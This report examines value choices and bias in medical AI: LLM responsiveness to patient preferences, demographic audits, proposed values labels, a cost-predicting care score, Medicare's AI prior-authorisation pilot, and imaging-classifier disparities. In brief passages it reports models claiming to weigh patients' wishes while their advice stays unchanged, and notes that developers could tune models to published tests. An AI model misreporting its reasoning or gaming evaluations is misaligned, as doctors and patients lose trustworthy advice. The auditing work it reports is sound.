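*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether stated patient preferences change the recommendations of four models. It used one cancer case and one heart case from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no preference stated, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

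Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Where a preference clearly called for more or less aggressive care, DeepSeek-R1 always moved in the right direction and Gemini 3 Pro did so 62.5% of the time. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more to preferences. The best two raised its rate of correct moves from 50% to 62.5%, which is one more correct answer out of eight, all on a single case. GPT-5.2 responded slightly less to the patient's values when Basu told it to list them before reasoning.

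This was a small pilot, and no clinician judged how far each recommendation should have shifted. A shift of half a point may sometimes be right. The results still give doctors reason to be wary of a model's statement that it has considered the patient's wishes, because the models produced this statement whether or not their advice changed.

Giving a model examples to follow can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and a co-author of both the growth-hormone article and the VALUEPRISM paper, decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients. Three models then did the same. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), all three did well on simple cases but agreed with Kohane much less when both patients were acutely ill. Sample decisions brought GPT-4 closer to Kohane's choices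 and moved Claude further away.

The experiment shows that one physician's choices are a narrow standard. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to record how professionals and lay people from many backgrounds make such decisions and how they think the decisions should be made. Researchers would then test whether models match the choices of people in, for example, rural India or a Chinese city, and whether developers can adjust the models that do not. This could stop one country's habits from becoming the default everywhere, but it would not help a patient who disagrees with her neighbours unless the model also responds to her own views.

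### How training text shapes advice

A model's defaults come from two stages of training. In the first, it learns from a huge body of text. In the second, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and the developer trains it to produce the kind of answers they prefer. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Kohane argues that the second stage matters more ethically than the first, because it teaches the model which people's perspective to put first. Outsiders have mostly studied the first stage, because some collections of training text are public.

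In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They then measured how much probability models trained only on The Pile assigned to sentences stating that patients with a given disease usually belong to a given group. Regardless of model size, these associations followed the counts and differed substantially from actual disease rates in the United States. The difference makes sense, because people write about a group and a disease together for many reasons besides how common the disease is.

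The counts are rough because they include "white" in "white blood cells" as a mention of race. Software to separate the two meanings proved impractical on so much text. Comparable official figures on actual rates existed for only 15 of the diseases. The study also shows a correlation, and the researchers did not control the text, so it cannot fully separate the text's influence on the models from other influences.

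In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine small models by combining three model designs with three bodies of text. One was HC4, a medical collection they assembled, and the other two came from the general web. Each model learned from the same amount of text. The researchers then gave the models cases of patients in pain and checked whether naming the patient's ethnicity, age or sex changed how likely each model was to prescribe particular drugs.

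Models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe pain drugs more readily when the prompt described the patient as Black than when it gave no ethnicity, while models trained on web text tended to prescribe them less readily. For elderly patients the pattern reversed, with the HC4 models prescribing opioids less readily and the web models prescribing pain relief more readily. Since models of the same design differed only in their training text, the text must account for much of the difference. Design mattered too, since models trained on identical text sometimes had different biases. All nine models were far smaller than those people use for medical advice, and the researchers expect some of these effects to weaken in larger models.

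HC4's makers documented it unusually well, which makes it a useful test of what disclosure can do. They list every source and its share of the total, and explain that they kept only English documents whose licences allow commercial use. Most of it is scientific articles. A careful reader of the list might worry about patients who rarely appear in English-language research, but couldn't predict from it that a model trained on these articles would recommend fewer opioids for elderly patients. The researchers discovered that only by training models and testing them.

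### Changing only the patient's background

Outsiders can run such tests on a commercial model without knowing anything about its training text. The largest so far, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The medical facts of a case stayed the same across its versions, so a consistent difference in the recommendations had to come from the description of the patient.

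*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results showing that all nine models treated some groups differently. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes than for those with low or middle incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

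The bias can harm disadvantaged patients through unnecessary care as well as through less care. An unnecessary invasive procedure harms a patient, and so can a psychiatric referral for someone who came in with a stomach ache. The result for scans is a more familiar inequity, since wealthier patients already get more tests in many health systems and the models may have learned this from text about them. Some differences could be defensible. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer if the patient has nowhere to recover. An audit like this can find a difference, but people have to decide whether it is unfair.

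Later studies have extended the method. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the biases varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for example, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases and varied both the patient's background and the amount of clinical detail. Varying the detail is useful because a model with little medical information might rely more on a demographic label. *Same child, different risk* (2026) examines how models explain obesity in children. It cites earlier evidence that four major commercial models repeated discredited medical claims about race. Such claims remain in the literature long after doctors abandon them,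 and a model trained on that literature learns them along with the corrections.

### What developers disclose

Few developers document their training text as thoroughly as the makers of HC4. OpenAI published safety and evaluation results for GPT-4 in a document similar to a model card, but Yu and colleagues note that the exact details of its training are not public. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) therefore measured links between diseases and demographic groups in datasets that developers often use, then compared them with GPT-4's answers and with actual US disease rates. Without GPT-4's own training text, the study could show a resemblance between the datasets and the answers but could not trace a particular bias to its source. Legal duties to summarise training data may make more information public, though a summary will rarely be detailed enough for counts like those of Chen and colleagues.

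Developers have been more open about the values they want their models to have. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Chandak and colleagues quote several considerations from it that the models are meant to weigh, including "people's autonomy and right to self-determination", protection from harm, individual wellbeing and equal treatment. These are close to the four principles, and neither list can settle a conflict without weights. A reader of Anthropic's list could not have predicted that Claude Opus 4.5 would place more than half its weight on avoiding harm and 5% on justice in VALUEPRISM. Anthropic may also have finished training that model before it completed the 2026 version of the constitution.

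### Labels for a model's values

If neither the training text nor a statement of intent reveals how a model will weigh a decision, developers could be required to publish the results of testing it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) makes this proposal. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* names Kohane as leader of the work. The proposal came out of a 2025 symposium on AI and human values in healthcare, which brought together clinicians, developers, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates (HMS Center for Bioethics, 2025).

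The proposed label, "Values In the Model", would work somewhat like the nutrition label on food. In one part, the developer would state whether it had deliberately tuned the tool towards a point of view, such as that of a hospital that earns more when it provides more care. The rest would come from independent tests of whether the tool tends towards aggressive or conservative treatment, how it balances autonomy against preventing harm, and how much it tries to save resources. The label would separate values about money and resources from values about the care of an individual patient.

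The proposal illustrates the first kind with a 60-year-old man who has lower back pain. A tool set up for a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan to rule out rare but serious causes, while one set up for an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so the financial motive is hard to notice without a label.

The proposal is to measure values with a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, public health experts and others would say what they would do in each case. In one trial case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements, and the question is whether to feed her by tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also divided. Using results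 from the whole library, a label could show that a tool's answers usually agree with those of most insurers and conflict with those of most patients. VALUEPRISM is an early version of this test in which physicians are the only human group.

Based on the results so far, a label for GPT-5.2 might give beneficence 68% and autonomy 6%, and rate its aggressiveness at 4 out of 5 for heart disease and 3 for cancer. The percentages depend on tags that physicians dispute, and the autonomy figure was out of date by July. The aggressiveness ratings come from a single case each, but if the difference between them is real, Basu is right that a model needs a separate label for each field of medicine.

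The growth-hormone letters raise a further difficulty, because a hospital or insurer can add standing instructions that patients never see, and these can change the advice without any change to the model. A label would therefore have to describe the installed product, including its instructions, and someone would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions changed. The proposal includes logging how tools behave in actual use, which would help catch such changes.

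A published test can also stop being useful. Its cases will probably end up in the training text of later models, and a developer could train a model to score well on them without changing how it advises real patients. The paper therefore proposes refreshing the library regularly. An organisation would have to maintain it, and the paper acknowledges that none yet combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Whoever maintains the library will also choose the cases and the groups to consult, and so will shape what counts as a normal set of values.

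Susan Wolf, a legal scholar and co-author of the proposal, argues that evaluators must also check whether AI tools respect patients' established rights. She made the argument in a webinar described in the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights*. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether a tool respects those rights. For example, most clinicians, and even most patients, might choose to treat a competent adult who has refused treatment. A tool that agreed with them would look well aligned on a label based on majority choices, but its advice could still be unlawful.

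## Cost as the target: a US care-management score and Medicare's coverage pilot

In the growth-hormone example, GPT-4 argued for the insurer because the researchers had asked it to. A payer's interest in spending less can also shape a system without such an instruction. US health systems, for example, chose patients for extra help using a commercial score that its developer had trained to predict each patient's costs. In a newer Medicare pilot, companies use AI to review doctors' requests for treatment, under contracts that pay them a share of the money Medicare saves.

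### A score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which may give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse, extra appointments and help with medicines. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to find the patients who most need them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one product that affected millions of people. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

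The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The software did not use race, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8.

The gap came from the target, which was the cost of a patient's care. Cost reflects only the care a person received, so it is an imperfect stand-in for illness, even though sick people use more care. Someone who cannot take time off work, lives far from a specialist or distrusts doctors will have a smaller bill for the same disease. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients.

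Suppose Anna and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Anna has paid sick leave and lives near her clinic, so she sees a specialist for each one, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Beth misses appointments she cannot get to, so her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year. If the programme accepts patients with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, Anna gets a nurse and Beth does not, although they are equally ill. Beth would need six conditions to qualify, so at the same score, patients in her position are sicker than patients in Anna's. Obermeyer and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern.

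More representative training data would not have fixed the problem. The score predicted cost well, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. It could distinguish patients like Beth without knowing their race because its inputs included past bills and treatments. If the developer had trained it only on people like Anna, it would have predicted a cost of $12,000 for anyone with four conditions, and Beth would have qualified. Adding thousands of people like Beth would have led it to estimate her likely cost correctly, at $8,000. Under-representation does serious damage in other systems, such as those that classify skin images, but here even a complete and accurate record of US health care would have reproduced the inequality of that care in the score.

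To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated a programme without the illness gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. By this estimate, the bias had excluded more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified.

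The researchers also trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer found the same bias in its own national data, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

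Choosing the replacement target, a count of conditions, is also a value judgement. The count gives mild and grave conditions equal weight and misses undiagnosed illness, which is most likely in people who seldom see a doctor. A programme might instead choose the patients a nurse could help most, who may be neither the sickest nor the most expensive. Even predicting cost would make sense for an insurer that ran the programme purely to avoid large bills, but it was a mistake to use a spending forecast to decide who needed help.

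Obermeyer and colleagues could find this because they had unusual access to the patients' scores, their inputs, the outcome the software predicted and the medical records needed to measure illness separately. One line naming cost as the target would have given a hospital more reason for suspicion than a description of the training data, which would have shown a large and ordinary set of insurance claims. US hospitals may soon have to ask for such details themselves, because a federal rule requiring developers to supply facts about many predictive tools ends on December 28, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains.

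### Medicare's pilot

Medicare is the US federal insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a doctor gives a treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring prior authorisation for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The services include steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for chronic wounds and kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured bones in the spine.

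A different technology company handles the requests in each state. Doctors' staff upload medical records to the company's website, and its software can approve a request within moments if it meets the criteria. A licensed clinician must sign off before the company refuses one, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Doctors may skip the request and treat the patient, but then the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays, according to RISE's *New report*.

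Medicare has good reason to check these services. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, which led a federal inspector to warn of fraud, and that a Medicare advisory commission had flagged kyphoplasty as overused. Unnecessary surgery exposes patients to risk without benefit. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, said the purpose was "not to deny care" but to protect patients from "unscrupulous" doctors. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre responsible for the pilot, said it aims to cut inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He also acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of the doctors who must now seek approval have done nothing wrong.

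### Paying for refusals

Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, but WISeR's companies receive a percentage of the savings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts that share at up to 20% in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). The companies earn nothing from a refusal that a patient or doctor successfully appeals, and CMS lowers their pay if they score badly on quality measures such as accuracy and speed. EFF sued CMS to obtain the programme's documents and found in them that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%.

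A simple calculation shows how weak that penalty could be. Suppose each refused treatment saves Medicare $1,000 and the company keeps 20%, or $200. Let N be the number of justified refusals, M the number of unjustified ones that nobody appeals, and c the cut for poor quality. The unjustified refusals pay off when

200(1 − c)(N + M) > 200N,

which simplifies to

M > N × c / (1 − c).

With a 10% cut, a company gains from unjustified refusals only if they number more than one-ninth of its justified ones. A company with 900 justified refusals would earn $180,000 at the full rate. If it added 100 unjustified refusals and took the 10% cut on all 1,000, it would still earn $180,000, and each further unjustified refusal would add $180. With a 5% cut, it would break even at about 47 unjustified refusals.

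This describes an incentive but doesn't show that any company acted on it. The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing cases and the risk of losing the contract, and CMS can withhold payment from a company that performs badly. It also assumes that nobody appeals, which matters because the company's income depends partly on how many patients give up. Appealing takes effort, and patients in pain may be the least able to do it.

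### What CMS told the companies

EFF's case page lists the documents that CMS has released so far, including contracts, status reports and letters to four of the six companies. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of the latest batch, more than 800 pages, on October 27. CMS wrote the letters between January and March, when the public knew of the problems mainly through complaints from doctors and hospitals.

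*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Innovaccer's Ohio website still did not work after an extended deadline, and CMS demanded a correction plan and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a shortened start-up period and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

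Only the letter to Virtix Health, the Washington company, questioned the refusals themselves. It mentioned blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance. EFF found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two companies together refused over 20,000. These numbers are reason to investigate, but finding out how many refusals were wrong would take an independent review of the patients' records.

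Much of the reported harm came from delays, regardless of what the AI recommended. A month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the full version was ready. Ohio doctors still described patients in severe pain whose procedures they could not schedule because they had received no answer. At the University of Washington's hospitals, urgent approvals that used to take one day were taking 15 to 20, according to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office. A company whose software approves every request can therefore still harm patients if doctors cannot get the tracking number they need for payment.

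### The Texas approval rates

The most quoted figures about WISeR's AI are from Texas, where companies' software supposedly approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised this to 84%. Nonalgorithmic presents these figures next to the records from EFF's lawsuit and concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the software did not approve. But EFF had already cited both figures in its March complaint, with The Washington Post as the source, before CMS released any records.

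PYMNTS relays the Post's account in more careful terms. About 62% of requests were approved "on the first submission", and the rate rose to 84% after physician review at Cohere Health, the Texas company. If the AI had rejected the other 38 of every 100 requests, and doctors had then approved 22 of them on the same files, they would have reversed 58% of those rejections. But some of the 22 may have passed because a clinic sent a missing document. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what paperwork to include, which suggests that missing paperwork explains part of the gap.

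In its complaint, EFF also compares these rates with those of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which approve more than 92% of requests at least in part. This comparison is also weak, because CMS chose WISeR's services believing that doctors overused them, so even a fair reviewer should refuse a larger share of them than of treatments in general.

The Texas figures still reflect a choice about how much patients' time matters. Reviewers eventually accepted 22 requests in every 100 that had not passed at first. A lower bar for instant approval would have spared many of those patients a wait, but Medicare would have paid for more treatments that failed its criteria. Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, told KFF Health News that its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. By that account, 12% of patients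 who meet the criteria have to wait for a person. The 88% figure does not measure how often the software approves requests that fail the criteria.

Clinician review protects patients only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions, and in this pilot the reviewers also work for companies that earn more from refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. Doctors suspect that AI invents such details, but Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any cases. Webb can argue that the refusal was wrong, but he would need a log of the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it to tell who or what made the mistake.

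### Which care disappeared

WISeR has already reduced treatment. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) summarises a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared electronic health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap narrowed in months four to six, perhaps because doctors had adapted to the process.

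The unadjusted figures support the idea that WISeR caused the drop. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that injections fell 7% in the pilot states and rose 14% elsewhere. The researchers also checked services that CMS planned to include but never did. These fell 2% in the pilot states and rose 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. The records included patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

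Neprash says the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. An injection not given saves the same amount whether or not the patient needed it. The care-management score has the same problem, since Beth's low bill could have meant either good health or poor access. Judging WISeR by its stated purpose would require tracking the pain, mobility and later treatment of patients who were refused or gave up. Delays may also cancel some of the savings. One New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that by the time a patient's back procedure was approved, the patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care.

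The two systems need different remedies. Obermeyer and colleagues could reduce the bias in the care-management score by changing its target, and its manufacturer cooperated. A WISeR company could train its software on perfect clinical judgements and still earn more by refusing more, so the contract needs to change instead. CMS could pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the decision. That would remove the reward for refusing, but it would also give companies less reason to look closely for waste. Alternatively, CMS could keep paying companies a share of the savings but penalize unjustified refusals much more heavily. Independent doctors would check a random sample of cases, so that the penalty does not depend on patients' appeals.

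The useful disclosure also differs. EFF still knows little about the data behind the companies' AI, which could contain biases of its own. But even complete documentation of that data would not have included the 20% share or the small penalty for poor quality. The trade magazine Modern Healthcare had reported the 20% share by the end of January, according to EFF's complaint, but the size of the penalty came out only in records EFF obtained by suing.

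### Challenging the payer

Similar disputes have reached the courts over Medicare Advantage, whose insurers receive a set payment for each member and can keep much of what they do not spend on care. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence in prior authorization review*, write that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have increased in recent years. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Patients' families accuse UnitedHealth of using the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The company says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge allowed the lawsuit to proceed, without deciding whether the accusations were true. If they are, even an accurate estimate of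 the average stay could harm patients who recover slowly, because they need longer than average.

Patients in the WISeR pilot can appeal a refusal, but an appeal does not change how Medicare pays the companies. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one spinal injection. He told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment. That would take him out of the pilot, but the rule would still apply to his neighbours.

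Congress can change the rule but had little chance to consider it before it took effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026) that CMS should have submitted to Congress the notice that launched WISeR. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11.

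## Chest X-ray and skin-image classifiers: who is in the training data

More representative training data would not have fixed the care-management score, but the mix of patients can matter much more in software that reads medical images. An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and estimates how likely it is to show each of several diseases. A hospital can use one to decide which patients a doctor sees first, so a sick patient whom the classifier marks as healthy may wait longer for care.

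### Changing the share of women

A classifier may do worse for women because it was trained on too few of them, or because the women and men in hospital records differ in other ways, such as age and illness. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of numbers by building training sets from 112,120 chest X-rays in a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set, and each disease appeared equally often in both sexes. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections and tested the models on men and women separately.

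The researchers measured performance by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Models trained on images from only one sex had lower AUCs for the other. When women supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for women was still significantly lower than with equal numbers of images from men and women. Models trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. The researchers saw the same tendency in a second collection, from Stanford, and with two other model designs.

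Including more women therefore helped women without measurably harming men, so a developer could hardly defend leaving them out as a trade-off. But developers need to know the proportion of women in their data to correct it. Larrazabal and colleagues noted that most public datasets of this kind did not state each patient's sex. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also did not list sex among the patient details that developers should report when seeking approval for such software.

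### Sick patients marked as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied data as hospitals collect it. They trained classifiers on three US collections, separately and then together, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labelled "no finding". Only the collection from a Boston hospital included race and insurance. There, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the classifier missed illness in Hispanic women more often than in White women.

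A shortage of images cannot fully explain this, since women supplied 48% of the Boston images. Using the same threshold for everybody may be part of the explanation. The groups with the most missed illness also tended to have the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of selective bias, because a model that was simply worse at reading some patients' X-rays would make more errors of both kinds. But a model that has learned that young people are rarely ill may give a sick 19-year-old a lower score than an equally sick 70-year-old, so a single threshold will miss more sick young people. Adding more young patients to the data would not necessarily help, because most of them would be healthy too.

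The pattern was also different in the NIH collection, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The estimate for people over 80 is based on very few images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a classifier will fail the same groups of its patients as it did in Boston.

### Skin tone and skin disease

Developers trained dermatology classifiers mainly on pictures of light skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) released Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 images and the first public one to combine varied skin tones with diagnoses confirmed in a laboratory. Researchers who use DDI compare groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

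Leading classifiers did markedly worse on the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists also did worse on images of dark skin and uncommon diseases, which matters because dermatologists often supply the labels from which classifiers learn. Further training on the DDI images closed the gap in classifier performance between light and dark skin. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the work, notes that the team could test only a few algorithms because most developers do not share theirs.

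More recent research suggests that the gap persists. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. For every 100 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, a classifier would rank about seven more pairs wrongly, on average, when the patients have darker skin.

Too few training images of dark skin may be only part of the reason classifiers are less accurate on it. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) examined the contrast between a patch of diseased skin and the skin around it. Most such patches are dark, so they stand out less on dark skin. Skin tone made a significant difference to accuracy in low-contrast images and almost none in high-contrast ones. A developer who used the same number of images for each skin tone might therefore still have images of dark skin that are harder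 to classify.

The choice of diseases in the training data may matter even more than skin tone. Public skin-image collections consist largely of possible cancers, while clinics in poorer areas mostly see conditions such as eczema, ringworm and scabies. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. They trained one model on 35,346 images from cancer-focused collections. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each disease category) was 0.62 on cancer images similar to its training data, but only 0.21 on a set consisting mostly of other conditions. Random guessing among the seven categories in that set would score 0.14.

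On DDI, the same model's accuracy differed by 0.14 between the best and worst skin-tone groups, and the worst group was the lightest. Three other models had gaps of 0.10 to 0.18, with no consistent direction. This is weak evidence against a skin-tone bias, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. The two drops are also hard to compare, since the DDI task was only to tell malignant from benign. But a collection perfectly balanced by skin tone could still fail a patient with scabies if it contained only cancers.

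Concentrating on cancer is a defensible value judgement, because missing a melanoma can be fatal, but it gives less help to people whose skin disease causes misery without being deadly. Correcting this may be fairly easy. DermLIP, a model trained on a wide range of skin diseases, reached 0.41 on the less familiar conditions after Kunwor and colleagues gave it ten labelled examples per category. The cancer model stayed at about 0.2 with the same number of examples.

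### Medical foundation models

Foundation models learn from very large and varied data, and people use them for many different tasks. Those that combine images with text can answer questions about a photograph. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that one such model, SkinGPT-4, had gaps between the lightest and darkest skin of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy and 0.15 in how useful its answers were to patients.

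*Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested models on ten common skin diseases and reported each model's score on the skin type where it did worst. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both did worst on type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. Guessing among ten diseases would give about 10%. The paper presents a competing model that scored better, so an independent test would be more convincing, but scores this low are still alarming.

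In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned by matching chest X-rays to radiologists' reports. Nobody had to label each image with a disease, which in theory reduces the risk of copying labellers' biases. On 666 Stanford images, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, or better. But its rates of missed illness differed more than the radiologists' did between men and women, old and young, and Black and White patients.

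The comparison by race probably rests on few people. If the test images had the same mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 came from Black patients. The evidence on age and sex is stronger. In the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly cleared sick women aged 18 to 40 at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than sick women over 80. In a Spanish collection, the miss rate differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

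### Why balanced data may not be enough

Labels can carry a bias that changing the number of patients from each group would not remove. Software produced most of the chest X-ray labels by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. If radiologists overlooked pneumonia more often in Black patients, more Black patients with pneumonia would be labelled healthy. A classifier trained on those labels would repeat the mistake, and a test that used the same labels would count it as a correct answer. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also note that nobody had checked whether the labelling software worked equally well for every group. DDI avoids much of this problem because its diagnoses come from biopsies.

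Classifiers can also identify a patient's self-reported race from scans. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research in which models did this even after the researchers had degraded the images until experts could not recognise them as medical. CheXzero's internal features predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists using the same X-rays did only slightly better than chance. A model can therefore use race even when it has been removed from the patient's record, and a doctor cannot tell from an X-ray whether the model has done so.

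Information such as a patient's age is harmful when a classifier uses it as a shortcut, a pattern that helps in the training data but has no medical basis. If most patients with enlarged hearts in the training data are old, the model can learn to treat signs of old age as evidence of an enlarged heart. It may then miss the condition in a 30-year-old.

To investigate shortcuts, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). Models whose internal features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex generally had larger gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. The researchers tried several corrections. One gave more weight during training to groups on which the model performed badly. Another trained a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal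 features, and adjusted the first network to make those guesses worse. At the original hospital, these methods could close the gap with little loss of overall AUC.

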